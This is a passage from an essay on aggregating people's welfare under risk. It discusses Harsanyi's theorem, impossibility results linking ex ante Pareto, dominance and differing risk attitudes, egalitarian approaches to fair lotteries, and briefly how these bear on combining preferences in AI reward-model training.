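Karni and Weymark accept that this scale depends on a value judgement, because it treats people as equally able to benefit even if moving from worst to best does far more for one person than for another. The scale also depends on which outcomes it includes. If Mia had a remote chance of getting £10,000, her utility would run from 0 to 100 before rescaling. The sure payment would then score 0.10 for her, and the flip would score 0.075. With Leo's scores unchanged, the totals would be 0.54 for the sure payment and 0.58 for the flip, so the agent would gamble. Whoever decides which outcomes count as possible can therefore change how much risk the agent takes.

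Other scales reflect other value judgements. *Fair Utilitarianism*, by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber, scales utilities so that transfers from rich to poor increase welfare and populations with more risk-averse people have lower welfare.

### Letting risk attitudes set the weights

Another response is to accept that utility mixes welfare with risk attitude and argue that society should add up utilities anyway. A person's attitude to risk then determines how much a gain in their welfare counts. Cibinel defends one such view, the risk priority view.

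Suppose again that a pound adds one unit of welfare for both Mia and Leo, and that an outcome's social score is the sum of 15√w for Mia and w for Leo, where w is each person's welfare. An extra unit of welfare for Mia counts for more than one for Leo when she has less than 56.25 units, and for less when she has more. If one of them must have 100 units and the other none, giving Mia the 100 is better (a score of 150 against 100). If one must have 225 and the other 100, giving Leo the 225 is better (375 against 325).

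This violates the principle that it doesn't matter who has which welfare level. Cibinel replies that the view is still impartial, because anyone with Mia's attitude would get the same treatment, and Mia's welfare counts for more in some cases and less in others. This reply answers the charge of favouritism but doesn't explain why Mia's attitude to gambles should affect her share when there is no gamble. A cautious person might reasonably want protection from risk without being willing to give up good outcomes that are certain.

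### Dietrich's average attitude

Dietrich instead tries to separate welfare from risk attitude. The method assumes that each person's attitude to risk in welfare is constant, so adding the same amount of welfare to every outcome of a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by that amount. A person's utility then has the form

U = (e^(ρw) − 1)/ρ

where w is welfare and ρ is negative for people who are averse to risk in welfare and positive for people who seek it. As ρ approaches zero, utility becomes equal to welfare. Dietrich also assumes that welfare has no upper or lower limit, and that a small gain is worth the same to everyone at some reference point, such as the poverty line. With these assumptions, people's choices between gambles reveal both w and ρ.

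The method gives Mia and Leo the same welfare function, a logarithm of money, so even Mia, who is cautious about money, counts as risk-seeking about welfare. This result depends largely on the claim that welfare has no limits, which is hard to test.

Dietrich argues that Harsanyi's approach makes society risk-neutral about welfare even if every member is risk-averse about it. The alternative, risk-impartial utilitarianism, adds up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then applies the average of people's ρ values to the total.

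However, applying an individual's risk attitude to total welfare can violate ex ante Pareto. Suppose two people both have ρ = −0.05, and one coin flip will give each of them either 10 units of welfare or none. Each values the flip at 4.38 units, so both prefer it to a sure 4. But the total is either 20 or 0, which society values at only 7.60, so society chooses the sure total of 8. With a million such people, society would prefer a guaranteed 0.0001 units each to the coin flip. This resembles the mistake of applying one shareholder's risk tolerance to a whole company. Applying the average attitude to welfare per person would avoid this problem, but conflicts would remain when people's risks offset each other, as Afryea's and Beom-seok's do.

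### When people disagree about the probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to agree on the odds. Suppose Mia thinks a project has an 80% chance of success and Leo thinks 20%. If only Mia's money depends on it, ex ante Pareto requires society to rank the options as she does, which means using 80%. If only Leo's money depends on it, society must use 20%. A society that maximises expected utility uses a single probability, so it can't do both. It could satisfy a weaker Pareto principle by giving one of them no weight.

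Philippe Mongin proved a general version of this result in 1995. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, extends it to people who consider a range of probabilities and find some more plausible than others. Society still has to ignore someone, even if people disagree only slightly, unless there is one set of probabilities that everyone considers most plausible.

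One solution is to keep ex ante Pareto and drop the requirement that society maximise expected utility. In *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) calculate each person's expected utility using that person's own probabilities, put it on a 0-to-1 scale and then combine the results. Their rules can also give more weight to people who score low on that scale.

The other solution is to drop ex ante Pareto when people agree only because their beliefs conflict. Mia and Leo might both want to bet each other £100 on the project, since each expects to win £60 on average. But the bet only moves money between them, and at least one is wrong about the odds. An agent with a better forecast could use its own probabilities while still deferring to their attitudes to risk, as a financial adviser can.

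### Adding up preferences in AI training

AI researchers often rely on Harsanyi's theorem when a system has to serve many people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes it as the usual technical argument for combining preferences and notes that the theorem requires people to share the same beliefs. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify adding up users' utilities when training language models. According to *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), most attempts to combine values in AI use some form of utilitarian sum or a majority vote.

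*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem requires the weights to stay the same in every situation. A developer who accepts the theorem's conditions couldn't give cautious users more weight in medical decisions than in travel bookings.

Ordinary training doesn't calculate Harsanyi's sum, however. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model learns to produce answers that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that this method treats the people making the comparisons as interchangeable, so the reward model combines their preferences when they disagree. These people also judge specific answers, whereas Harsanyi's utilities come from choices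 between prospects, so their judgements may contain little information about risk attitudes.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the standard method can behave like a Borda count, which scores an option by how often it beats the others and ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose three people with Leo's preferences and two with Mia's compare the coin flip with the sure £100, and each always picks the option they prefer. The flip wins by three votes to two. But if we add up their utilities on the 0-to-1 scale, the sure payment wins by 2.67 to 2.50, because the two cautious people have much stronger preferences than the other three.

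A linear reward model scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes proofs that such a model, even with optimal training, can score one answer above another that everyone prefers. A developer who trains an agent with such a model can't use Harsanyi's theorem to defend the agent's choices, because they may violate the Pareto principle, which the theorem depends on.

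## When respecting everyone's risk attitude leads to worse outcomes: the impossibility results

An agent can choose the option that two people both prefer even though another option is certain to turn out better. Suppose it must choose between two plans for Ann and Bob, and a fair coin decides how each plan turns out. The table gives their welfare on a scale that allows comparisons between Ann and Bob.

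| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: Ann | 40 | 40 |
| Plan A: Bob | 100 | 0 |
| Plan B: Ann | 101 | 1 |
| Plan B: Bob | 40 | 40 |

Ann has the risk function r(p) = p². Plan B is worth 1 + 0.25 × 100 = 26 to her, so she prefers plan A, which gives her a sure 40. Bob is risk-neutral about welfare. Plan A is worth 50 to him, so he prefers it to the sure 40 he gets under plan B. Both prefer plan A, so ex ante Pareto favours it.

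If the coin lands heads, however, plan A leaves one person with 100 and the other with 40, while plan B leaves one with 101 and the other with 40. If it lands tails, plan A leaves one with 40 and the other with 0, while plan B leaves one with 40 and the other with 1. Unless it matters who has which level, plan B has the better outcome either way, so it statewise dominates plan A.

The guaranteed loss can be much larger than one unit. If both sure amounts rise to 49 and Ann's gamble pays 123 or 23, Ann still prefers plan A, by 49 to 48, and so does Bob, by 50 to 49. But plan B produces 23 more units in total whichever way the coin lands.

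### How little disagreement it takes

The example needs only a gamble that has different certainty equivalents for Ann and Bob. If a coin flip between 100 and 0 is worth 39 to Ann and 41 to Bob, he prefers it to a sure 40 and she doesn't. Adding a small enough bonus to both results of Ann's flip makes plan B's outcomes better, but she still prefers the sure 40. The example works whether people maximise expected utility or follow Buchak's formula.

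If Ann and Bob valued the flip equally, they could not both want plan A. Bob would want it only if the flip were worth more than 40, and then Ann would prefer her own slightly better flip to a sure 40.

In 2020 the philosopher Simon Blessenohl proved a general result of this kind. As Cibinel restates it, four claims can't all be true:

1. People can reasonably have different attitudes to risk in their own welfare.
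2. If everyone prefers one option to another, it is better (ex ante Pareto).
3. If an option's outcome is at least as good in every state, the option is at least as good (statewise dominance, including ties).
4. Two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same welfare levels, whoever has which (anonymity).

Without Ann's extra unit, plan B gives her 100 or 0, and both people still prefer plan A. But under either plan, one person gets 100 and the other 40 on heads, and one gets 40 and the other 0 on tails. By anonymity, the two plans' outcomes are equally good in each state, so by statewise dominance the plans are equally good. This contradicts ex ante Pareto, which requires plan A to be better because both people prefer it.

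### Nissan-Rozen's trilemma

Someone who cares greatly about equality might not accept that plan B's outcomes are better, because on heads it widens the gap between Ann and Bob from 60 to 61. Nissan-Rozen (2020), in *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty*, closes this loophole with an example in which one option is better for both total welfare and equality. Here it is with Ann and Bob as the two people affected:

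| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option C: Ann | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Option C: Bob | 0 | 7 |
| Option D: Ann | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Option D: Bob | 1.9 | 4.9 |

Bob values option C at 3.5 and option D at 3.4. Ann values C at 2.7 and D at 1.9 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.65. Both prefer C, but D produces a higher total in each state (3.8 against 2.7 in one, 9.8 against 9.7 in the other) and divides it equally between them.

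The trilemma is that ex ante Pareto, Pluralism and the Common Principle cannot all hold. Pluralism allows people to give an outcome more or less weight than its probability. The Common Principle ranks an option higher if it is certain to bring a larger total, more equally divided. Utilitarians, egalitarians and people who give priority to the worse off all accept the Common Principle. Nissan-Rozen proves that if one of two people is risk-neutral and the other gives two equally likely states even slightly different weights, the conflict arises for some pair of options.

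Requiring everyone to share a risk attitude doesn't always help. Suppose two risk-seeking people both have r(p) = √p, and a coin flip will give one of them 10 units and the other nothing. Each values the flip at 7.07, so both prefer it to getting 6 units each for certain, even though the certain option gives them more in total and divides it equally. Nissan-Rozen reports that if they instead share a cautious attitude, the conflict with the Common Principle does not arise under Buchak's formula.

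The trilemma is also a problem for Buchak's equal-chance argument for giving priority to the worse off. A chooser who would prefer option C whether they turned out to be Ann or Bob should choose C. But the Common Principle, which follows from giving priority to the worse off, favours D. Buchak avoids the contradiction by assuming that the chooser doesn't know how risk attitudes vary across society. Nissan-Rozen finds this assumption hard to justify, because Buchak lets the chooser know how people's utilities vary, and the chooser is already impartial if they don't know who they will be.

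### When a whole group's attitude changes

Afryea and Beom-seok's shared preference conflicted with total welfare unless the agent ranked equal outcomes highly enough. Cibinel proves that no fixed ranking of welfare levels can remove this conflict for every group. An example is the choice between a coin flip that gives one person 10 units and the other none, and a guaranteed 5 units each.

A coin flip gives one of two people 10 and the other nothing. If both have r(p) = √p, each values the flip at 7.07 and prefers it to a sure 5. By ex ante Pareto, the flip is then better, so at least one of its outcomes must be better than 5 each. Since the outcomes differ only in who gets the 10, both must be better. If both people instead have r(p) = p², each values the flip at 2.5 and prefers the sure 5. By the same reasoning, 5 each must then be better than 10 for one and nothing for the other. The ranking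 reverses even though the welfare levels are the same in both cases.

Cibinel's first theorem therefore concludes that welfarism, the view that only welfare levels matter to how good an outcome is, conflicts with these premises:

- Reasonable people can be risk-averse or risk-seeking about their welfare.
- Ex ante Pareto holds.
- An option is better if its outcome is better in every state, and it can be better only if its outcome is better in some state.
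- When everyone has the same risk attitude, it doesn't matter who gets which prospect.

The theorem also assumes that the options in the example exist. It uses a restricted form of ex ante Pareto, which applies only when everyone has the same evidence, agrees about the probabilities and has rational preferences about their own welfare. An agent therefore can't dismiss their shared preference as ignorant or confused.

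### Comparing how well off two people are

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find a conflict that arises even before anyone adds up welfare. They want to compare how well off two people are, using three principles:

- Statewise dominance: someone who is at least as well off in every state is at least as well off overall.
- Respect for preferences: a person is better off with the prospect they prefer.
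- Irrelevance: when there is no risk, risk attitudes make no difference to how well off people are, provided they rank certain outcomes in the same way.

Suppose Ann and Bob both want more money and have the same needs. A coin flip will pay £10,000 or £40,000. Ann's utility is the square root of her income, so she values the flip at £22,500. Bob is risk-neutral in money, so he values it at £25,000.

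By irrelevance, Ann and Bob are equally well off if they have the same income once the coin has landed, so by statewise dominance they are equally well off with the flip. They are also equally well off with a sure £24,000. But Bob is better off with the flip than with £24,000, and Ann is worse off with it. Bob must therefore be better off than Ann with the flip, which contradicts the conclusion that they are equally well off with it.

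Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that the principles conflict even in whole populations where everyone is equally well off in every state, so the conflict doesn't depend on inequality. The puzzle matters for an agent that tries to help whichever user is worse off, because it must decide whether a cautious user counts as worse off than a bold one with the same prospects.

### Making society more cautious when its members are

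If everyone becomes more cautious, it seems natural that an agent acting for all of them should too. *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (Hayashi, 2020) combines this requirement with ex ante Pareto and the assumption that individuals and society both maximise expected utility. It shows that society must then copy one person's preferences, and must keep copying the same person however people's risk attitudes change, as long as their rankings of riskless outcomes stay the same.

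Under Harsanyi's theorem, society ranks outcomes by the weighted sum of people's utilities, so changing the shape of those utilities changes the ranking even when the outcomes involve no risk. Suppose two people have equal weights and utilities equal to their incomes. Society then prefers £100 for one and nothing for the other (a sum of 100) to £40 each (a sum of 80). If both people become more cautious and their utilities become the square roots of their incomes, society prefers £40 each, by 12.6 to 10.

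If a society chooses the option with the highest total expected utility, making its members more cautious can lead it to accept a gamble it would otherwise refuse. Suppose two people face a choice between a certain £100 for one of them and nothing for the other, and a gamble with a 90% chance of £40 each and a 10% chance of nothing for either. If each person's utility equals their income, the gamble has a total expected utility of 72, against 100 for the certain option, so society refuses it. If each person is more cautious, with utility equal to the square root of their income, the totals are 11.4 for the gamble and 10 for the certain option, so society accepts the gamble.

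Hayashi notes that economists can still define a group's risk tolerance when the group shares a total efficiently, as Ines and Omar did by splitting a gamble 20–80. The difficulty arises when society also has to rank other ways of dividing the money.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

People may also be cautious because they don't know the probabilities. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, studies a broad class of preferences that includes many models of this caution. Suppose individuals and society all have preferences in this class, society satisfies ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance, and people's tastes differ enough. Then everyone must maximise expected utility and use the same probabilities.

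Suppose Ann and Bob know only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 70%, and both judge a gamble by its expected utility under the least favorable probability in that range. One option gives Ann 100 units of utility if it rains and Bob 100 if it doesn't. Each values this gamble at 30, so both prefer an option that gives each of them 40 for sure. But if society gives their utilities equal weight, the gamble yields a total of 100 whether or not it rains, compared with 80 for the sure option.

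Zuber assumes that people maximise expected utility when they know the probabilities, so the theorem does not cover Buchak's formula applied to a fair coin. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) reports a severe impossibility result for a related unanimity principle, even when everyone has the same set of possible probabilities.

### If Ann and Bob can trade

An agent can sometimes avoid the conflict by changing the options. Suppose the numbers in the original example are thousands of pounds, and Ann's and Bob's attitudes to risk carry over to money. The agent could choose plan B and arrange for them to swap results, so that Ann gets the sure 40 and Bob gets 101 or 1. If Bob also gives Ann 0.5, she ends up with 40.5 and he gets 100.5 or 0.5. Both prefer this to plan A because each gets more money whichever way the coin lands.

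An agent that invests money for several people should therefore look for such a swap before overriding anyone's risk attitude. But when people can't transfer what is at stake, such as a chance of being cured of an illness, the agent has to give up one of the principles.

### Giving up ex ante Pareto

An agent that gives up ex ante Pareto can choose plan B. It would do so under Dietrich's proposal to apply an average risk attitude to total welfare, because plan B's total is higher whether the coin lands heads or tails. Alex Voorhoeve and Marc Fleurbaey also reject ex ante Pareto, in their case because it can conflict with equality in the final outcomes.

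Nissan-Rozen thinks that anyone who denies that unanimity counts must explain why. Mistaken beliefs can't be the explanation here, because Ann and Bob agree about the coin.

Accepting unanimity only when people choose between outcomes that are certain would instead leave the principle with hardly any practical use. Nissan-Rozen points out that almost nothing people receive is certain. The value of money depends on inflation, a house may burn down, and a patient's body may reject a transplanted kidney.

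A better explanation might be that the group has reasons to raise total welfare or divide it more equally, even if no member has those reasons. Critics of egalitarianism often object to the idea that something can make an outcome better without being better for anyone. Nissan-Rozen argues that utilitarians who accept differing risk attitudes may need this idea too.

The agent would also have to justify plan B to Ann and Bob. If the coin lands heads, Bob gets 40 instead of the 100 he would get under plan A. If it lands tails, Ann gets 1 instead of 40. The agent can point to a higher total, but one of them will always be worse off than under the plan they both wanted.

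### Giving up statewise dominance

An agent that gives up statewise dominance can choose plan A while accepting that plan B's outcomes are better. Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* describes a related approach that keeps ex ante Pareto and applies a concern for equality to people's expected utilities. Fleurbaey attributes it to Peter Diamond and to Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, among others. Johann Frick and Nissan-Rozen also defend relaxing statewise dominance in some cases where it conflicts with ex ante Pareto and equality.

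The drawback is that the agent may make plans it will want to abandon. Suppose it chooses plan A but can still switch after the coin lands. If it judges outcomes by their welfare levels, it will switch to plan B whether the coin lands heads or tails. Ann and Bob would both want to prevent the switch by making the choice binding before the coin lands, or by keeping the result from the agent.

Fleurbaey and Zuber consider this the least appealing solution to their puzzle. They imagine an education programme that makes people less risk-averse but costs them money. Suppose Ann has an equal chance of earning £10,000 or £40,000. A course would make her risk-neutral but reduce these incomes to £9,000 and £37,000. Her certainty equivalent would rise from £22,500 to £23,000, so an agent that compared certainty equivalents would enrol her, even though she would be poorer in either case. Once the agent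 knew which income she would receive, it would have no reason to continue the course.

### Letting risk attitudes or past choices affect how good an outcome is

Another way to choose plan A is to deny that plan B's outcomes are better. Cibinel's second theorem shows what this requires. If people can reasonably differ about risk, and ex ante Pareto and the same link between options and outcomes hold, then at least one of these principles must be false:

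- When there is no risk, it doesn't matter who gets which welfare level.
- Two outcomes are equally good if each person has the same welfare in both.

The risk priority view rejects the principle that it doesn't matter who gets which level of welfare. Suppose Ann maximises expected utility, with utility equal to the square root of her welfare, and still prefers plan A. If the agent scores an outcome by adding 15√w for Ann and w for Bob, where w is each person's welfare, as it did for Mia and Leo, plan A scores higher on both heads (194.9 to 190.7) and tails (94.9 to 55), so ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance now agree.

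The agent uses the same score for choices that involve no risk. If it could give either 40 units to Ann or 94 to Bob, with nothing for the other, it would choose Ann. Users would therefore have a reason to misreport their risk attitudes to get a larger share.

Fleurbaey and Zuber regard a related view as one of two reasonable ways to resolve their puzzle. This view treats risk aversion as a burden, so Ann counts as worse off than Bob even when they have the same certain income. The risk priority view instead treats them as equally well off but gives their welfare different weights.

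One can instead reject the principle that outcomes with the same welfare are equally good. Cibinel describes a unanimity rule, under which an outcome is better if it came from an option that everyone preferred. The agent could then choose plan A and regard either of its outcomes as better than either of plan B's. But this means ranking 40 for Ann and nothing for Bob above 101 for Ann and 40 for Bob, even though both people are better off in the second outcome. The rule also gives no ranking when people disagree.

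Less extreme views of this kind face a similar problem. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved in 2001 that, given a widely accepted continuity assumption, any view that ranks one outcome above another when each person is equally well off in both will sometimes fail to prefer an outcome in which everyone is better off.

*Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (Cibinel 2022) offers another way out of Blessenohl's dilemma, based on the complaints people could make about a choice. In the later paper, Cibinel groups this proposal with views that allow outcomes with equal welfare to differ in value, and acknowledges that the proposal is not yet a full theory. Cibinel favours finding a theory that respects both welfare and autonomy, but leaves open how it would avoid these costs.

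### Denying that the different attitudes are reasonable

The last way to avoid the impossibility is to deny that Ann and Bob can reasonably differ about risk in welfare. Zhao's argument that people should maximise expected value in moral decisions offers some support for this. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) derive the maximisation of expected total welfare from two weak dominance principles, together with other assumptions. Someone who finds those premises more convincing than the claim that risk attitudes can reasonably differ has a reason to reject the claim.

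An agent that applies the same risk attitude to both people chooses plan B, whichever attitude it applies. By Buchak's formula, if a coin flip between 100 and 0 is worth c under that attitude, plan A is worth 40 + c in total and plan B is worth (c + 1) + 40. The agent doesn't need to know c, but it must tell at least one person that their own attitude should not count.

A milder version is Broome and Greaves's view that choices under risk help define the units of welfare. On this view, if Ann and Bob weigh the numbers in the table differently, those numbers can't all measure welfare. Cibinel objects that if you care only about the welfare of someone in pain, you should hope that they are in less pain, whatever their attitude to risk. But if risk attitudes help determine welfare, some greater pain in a risk-seeking person would be no worse than a lesser pain in a risk-averse one.

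The numbers could also be wrong because they leave out something Ann cares about. Nissan-Rozen considers someone who prefers 27 more years of life for certain to an even chance of 19 or 49. This person might value later years less, or find it distressing not to know how long they will live. If the description of each outcome included these reasons, the person might turn out to be risk-neutral.

This won't explain every case. Richard Bradley suggests that some reasons may concern the risk itself rather than any of its outcomes. Dylan Murray and Buchak argue that two people can have the same reasons and still reasonably weigh them differently.

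It is still worth asking Ann why she dislikes the gamble before overriding her. If worrying until the coin lands would lower her welfare by 2 units, plan B actually gives her 99 or −1. If Bob wouldn't worry about his own gamble, plan A then has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands, and the agent can give both of them what they want.

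## Judging a policy by people's prospects or by its outcomes, and fair chances

Respect for people's prospects can conflict with good outcomes even when everyone has the same attitude to risk. Suppose a hospital has one dose of antidote and two poisoned patients, Rosa and Tom, who have equal claims to it. Anyone left untreated will die. The hospital's allocation system can toss a coin for the dose, split it, or give it to Tom. Both patients swallowed the same poison, which is equally likely to be either of two. Half a dose cures one poison and does nothing against the other, so splitting the dose saves both patients or neither.

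| Option | Rosa's chance of dying | Tom's chance of dying | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | One for certain |
| Split the dose | 50% | 50% | None or two, equally likely |
| Give it to Tom | 100% | 0% | One for certain |

Each option causes one death on average. Someone who wants the patients to have equal prospects will toss the coin or split the dose. Someone who wants to avoid large death tolls will toss the coin or give the dose to Tom. Someone who wants people to end up equally well off will split the dose, because Rosa and Tom will then both live or both die. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) likewise distinguish the number of deaths, the fairness of the process and the fairness of the result. In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, Fishburn (1984) studied two-person cases like this one and worked out which of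 six principles of equity are compatible.

Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a planner who knows the probabilities can judge policies both ex ante, by people's prospects, and ex post, by the final outcomes. Harsanyi's weighted sum satisfies both, but with equal weights it ranks the three options equally, because the patients' expected utilities add up to 1 under each option if living counts as 1 and dying as 0.

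### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that a lottery between people with equal claims is better than simply picking one of them. Harsanyi's conditions rule this out. If W is the social value of an outcome and society maximises expected utility, then

value of the toss = ½W(Rosa dies) + ½W(Tom dies)

If the two deaths are equally bad, this equals W(Rosa dies), the value of giving Tom the dose. Diamond thought society owed Rosa a "fair shake", so he rejected the assumption that society's ranking should follow expected utility.

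John Broome keeps the assumption but redescribes the outcomes. "Rosa dies after having an even chance" is less unfair than "Rosa dies without ever having had a chance", so the toss has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, see some truth in this, but point out that it leaves open exactly how to describe the outcomes and whether any description avoids contradictions.

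Broome's reply also depends on what makes lotteries fair. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) discusses two accounts. On the first, a lottery is fair because it prevents favouritism, so a system everyone knows is impartial doesn't need to toss a coin. On the second, a chance of survival is itself something to share equally, so tossing a coin is fairer to Rosa even if she loses.

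### Equal prospects and the second toss

An ex ante egalitarian planner takes each person's expected utility, applies a function φ that rises less and less steeply, and adds up the results. With φ(x) = √x, tossing the coin and splitting the dose both score √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41, while giving Tom the dose scores 1.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, derive a version of this view from axioms. They replace the requirement that society maximise expected utility with two assumptions. The first is that if society ranks two policies equally but people disagree about which is better, a fair coin toss between them is better than either. The second is that a lottery between two such policies with uneven odds is equally good whichever policy gets the larger chance. Social welfare must then be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, such as U₁ + U₂ + U₁U₂. If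 Rosa gets the dose with probability p and Tom gets it otherwise, social welfare is 1 + p(1 − p). This is 1 if either patient is certain to get the dose, 1.22 if one has twice the other's chance, and 1.25 with a fair coin.

If Tom wins the toss, the system can give him the dose or toss again. Rosa is certain to die if Tom gets the dose and has an even chance if the system tosses again, so the reasoning that favoured the first toss now favours another. The same is true after every toss, so a system that keeps following this reasoning will never give anyone the dose. As Fleurbaey reports, Epstein and Segal answer that decisions can depend on the past. Rosa has already had her chance, so the system doesn't need to toss again. People usually treat lotteries this way, but a planner must then decide which past lotteries count. For example, someone who lost a draw for a different drug last year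 might ask for better odds this time.

Fleurbaey raises a second difficulty for ex ante egalitarianism. Suppose climate change will either benefit the high latitudes and harm the low ones or do the reverse, and the distribution of welfare will be much worse either way than it would be without climate change. If each person's possible gain balances their possible loss, nobody's expected utility falls. Ex ante egalitarianism then implies that climate change does no harm, even though it also implies that either outcome would be a disaster.

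### Equal outcomes

The usual form of ex post egalitarianism applies φ to people's final utilities, adds up the results and averages over the possible outcomes. Since √1 = 1 and √0 = 0, this average is just the expected number of survivors, so this view too ranks the three options equally.

It can also make society more cautious than its members when there is no inequality. Suppose another drug would leave both patients alive in poor health, with a utility of 0.3 each. Both would rather split the antidote, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. But the other drug scores √0.3 + √0.3 = 1.10 and splitting the antidote scores 1, so society would choose the other drug.

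Fleurbaey avoids both problems with the equally distributed equivalent, e, the utility that would make an outcome just as good if everyone had it:

e = φ⁻¹[(φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ))/n]

The planner calculates e for each possible outcome and takes the average, weighted by probability. Replacing each person's actual utility with e turns a policy into a gamble in which everyone shares the same fate, so the planner can value it as each of them would. Fleurbaey proves that a planner must rank policies this way if they accept statewise dominance, ordinary Pareto when there is no risk, and ex ante Pareto when everyone shares the same fate.

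With φ(x) = √x, an outcome with one survivor has an equivalent of (½)² = 0.25. Tossing the coin and giving Tom the dose both score 0.25, while splitting the dose scores 0.5.

This method conflicts with ex ante Pareto when people's fates differ. If half a dose were only 30% likely to work, splitting it would still score 0.3, more than the toss. But both patients would prefer the toss, which gives each a 50% chance of living. Splitting the dose would also raise the average number of deaths from 1 to 1.4.

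The ranking can also depend on people whom the decision doesn't affect. Suppose Tom has a utility of 2 either way, and Rosa can have 2 for certain or flip a coin for 4.5 or nothing. Rosa prefers the flip, but the planner refuses it because it scores only 1.81, against 2 for the certain option. If Tom had a utility of 0, the planner would choose the flip, which would score 0.56 against 0.50. An agent using this method couldn't decide for Rosa without knowing how well off everyone else was, including, in principle, people who have already died. Fleurbaey proves that a planner must use a weighted sum of utilities if it accepts statewise dominance and lets a group take any shared risk its members want, whatever the situation of those who face no risk. Fleurbaey defends the method by arguing that it is reasonable to worry about risks that could leave future generations worse off than their ancestors.

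*Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) extends the method to people with different risk attitudes. Suppose one coin flip decides whether Rosa and Tom each get £100 or both get nothing, and Rosa values the flip at £25 and Tom at £50. In one version, the planner ranks the flip as if Rosa had £25 and Tom £50 for certain. With the square-root formula, this is worth about £36.40 each. A planner who cared only about the worst-off person would value it at £25 each, and so adopt the more cautious person's attitude.

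### Choosing as if fully informed

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve use the case of Teresa to defend overriding ex ante Pareto. Teresa can help two children, Adam and Bill, who are going blind. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, at a utility of 0.8 each. The other would leave one child with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child is equally likely to get perfect sight. The second medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, so a guardian acting for either child would choose it.

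Suppose the guardians knew which child would lose. They would disagree, and Teresa, who gives priority to the worse off, would side with the loser, whichever child it was, and choose the first medicine, which gives both children 0.8. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, because if you know you would rank two options the same way in every possible state, you should already rank them that way. Their principle doesn't imply this when only one person is at risk or everyone shares the same fate, because the better choice then depends on how the gamble turns out.

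The argument works only if the concern for equality is fairly strong. With the square-root formula, utilities of 1 and 0.65 are as good as 0.816 each, so even a fully informed Teresa would choose the second medicine. She would choose the first if φ(x) = −1/x, because those utilities would then be only as good as 0.788 each.

One reply is that the losing child had a fair chance of perfect sight. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that, if chances matter in themselves, this could be enough to favour the second medicine. Another reply is that Teresa should respect the wishes of competent adults. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that the medicine is hers to give, so she takes no decision away from anyone, and that it is unclear whether deferring to poorly informed preferences promotes autonomy. Their point about autonomy is less convincing, because the patients would be as well informed as anyone could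 be.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve concede that an agent whom each person has charged with serving their expected interests may well have good reason to do what everyone prefers. In 2009 a US task force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the task force's members were partly the women's agents, but were also public officials who should have given extra weight to those who would end up worst off.

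Other critics question the ex ante Pareto principle. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a shared preference binds society only when people also share their reasons for it. Adam's and Bill's guardians do not, since they hope for opposite results. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is incompletely defined. The second medicine is better for "Adam" but worse for "the child who will lose", even if they are the same child. If the principle required a policy to be better for people under every such description, it would no longer favour the second medicine.

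### Equal risks and large accidents

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that a planner who scores policies by the number of deaths, and who prefers to equalise individual risks, must be risk-seeking about the number of deaths. Suppose Rosa and Tom have independent chances of dying, p and q, and the planner gives d deaths the value u(d). If p + q stays the same, making the two risks more equal raises pq, the chance that both die. The chance that neither dies rises by the same amount, and the chance of exactly one death falls by twice as much. The planner can therefore favour more equal risks only if

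u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1)

This means preferring a 50% chance that both people die and a 50% chance that neither does over the certainty that exactly one dies. Such a planner would rather split the antidote between them than toss a coin to decide who gets all of it.

The coin toss gives Rosa and Tom equal risks with no chance that both die. This is possible because their risks are linked, so that one lives exactly when the other dies. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that Keeney assumed independent risks, which limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes. A planner who controls how people's risks are linked can sometimes avoid the conflict.

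It isn't obvious that a planner should avoid large death tolls. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, give one example that favors avoiding them and one that doesn't. The US President and Vice President fly separately so that one crash can't kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling thought that a family of four choosing among four planes, one of them defective, should fly together, because if they split up, one of them will certainly die and leave the others to grieve. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, also want to allow for concern about how many others a person dies with.

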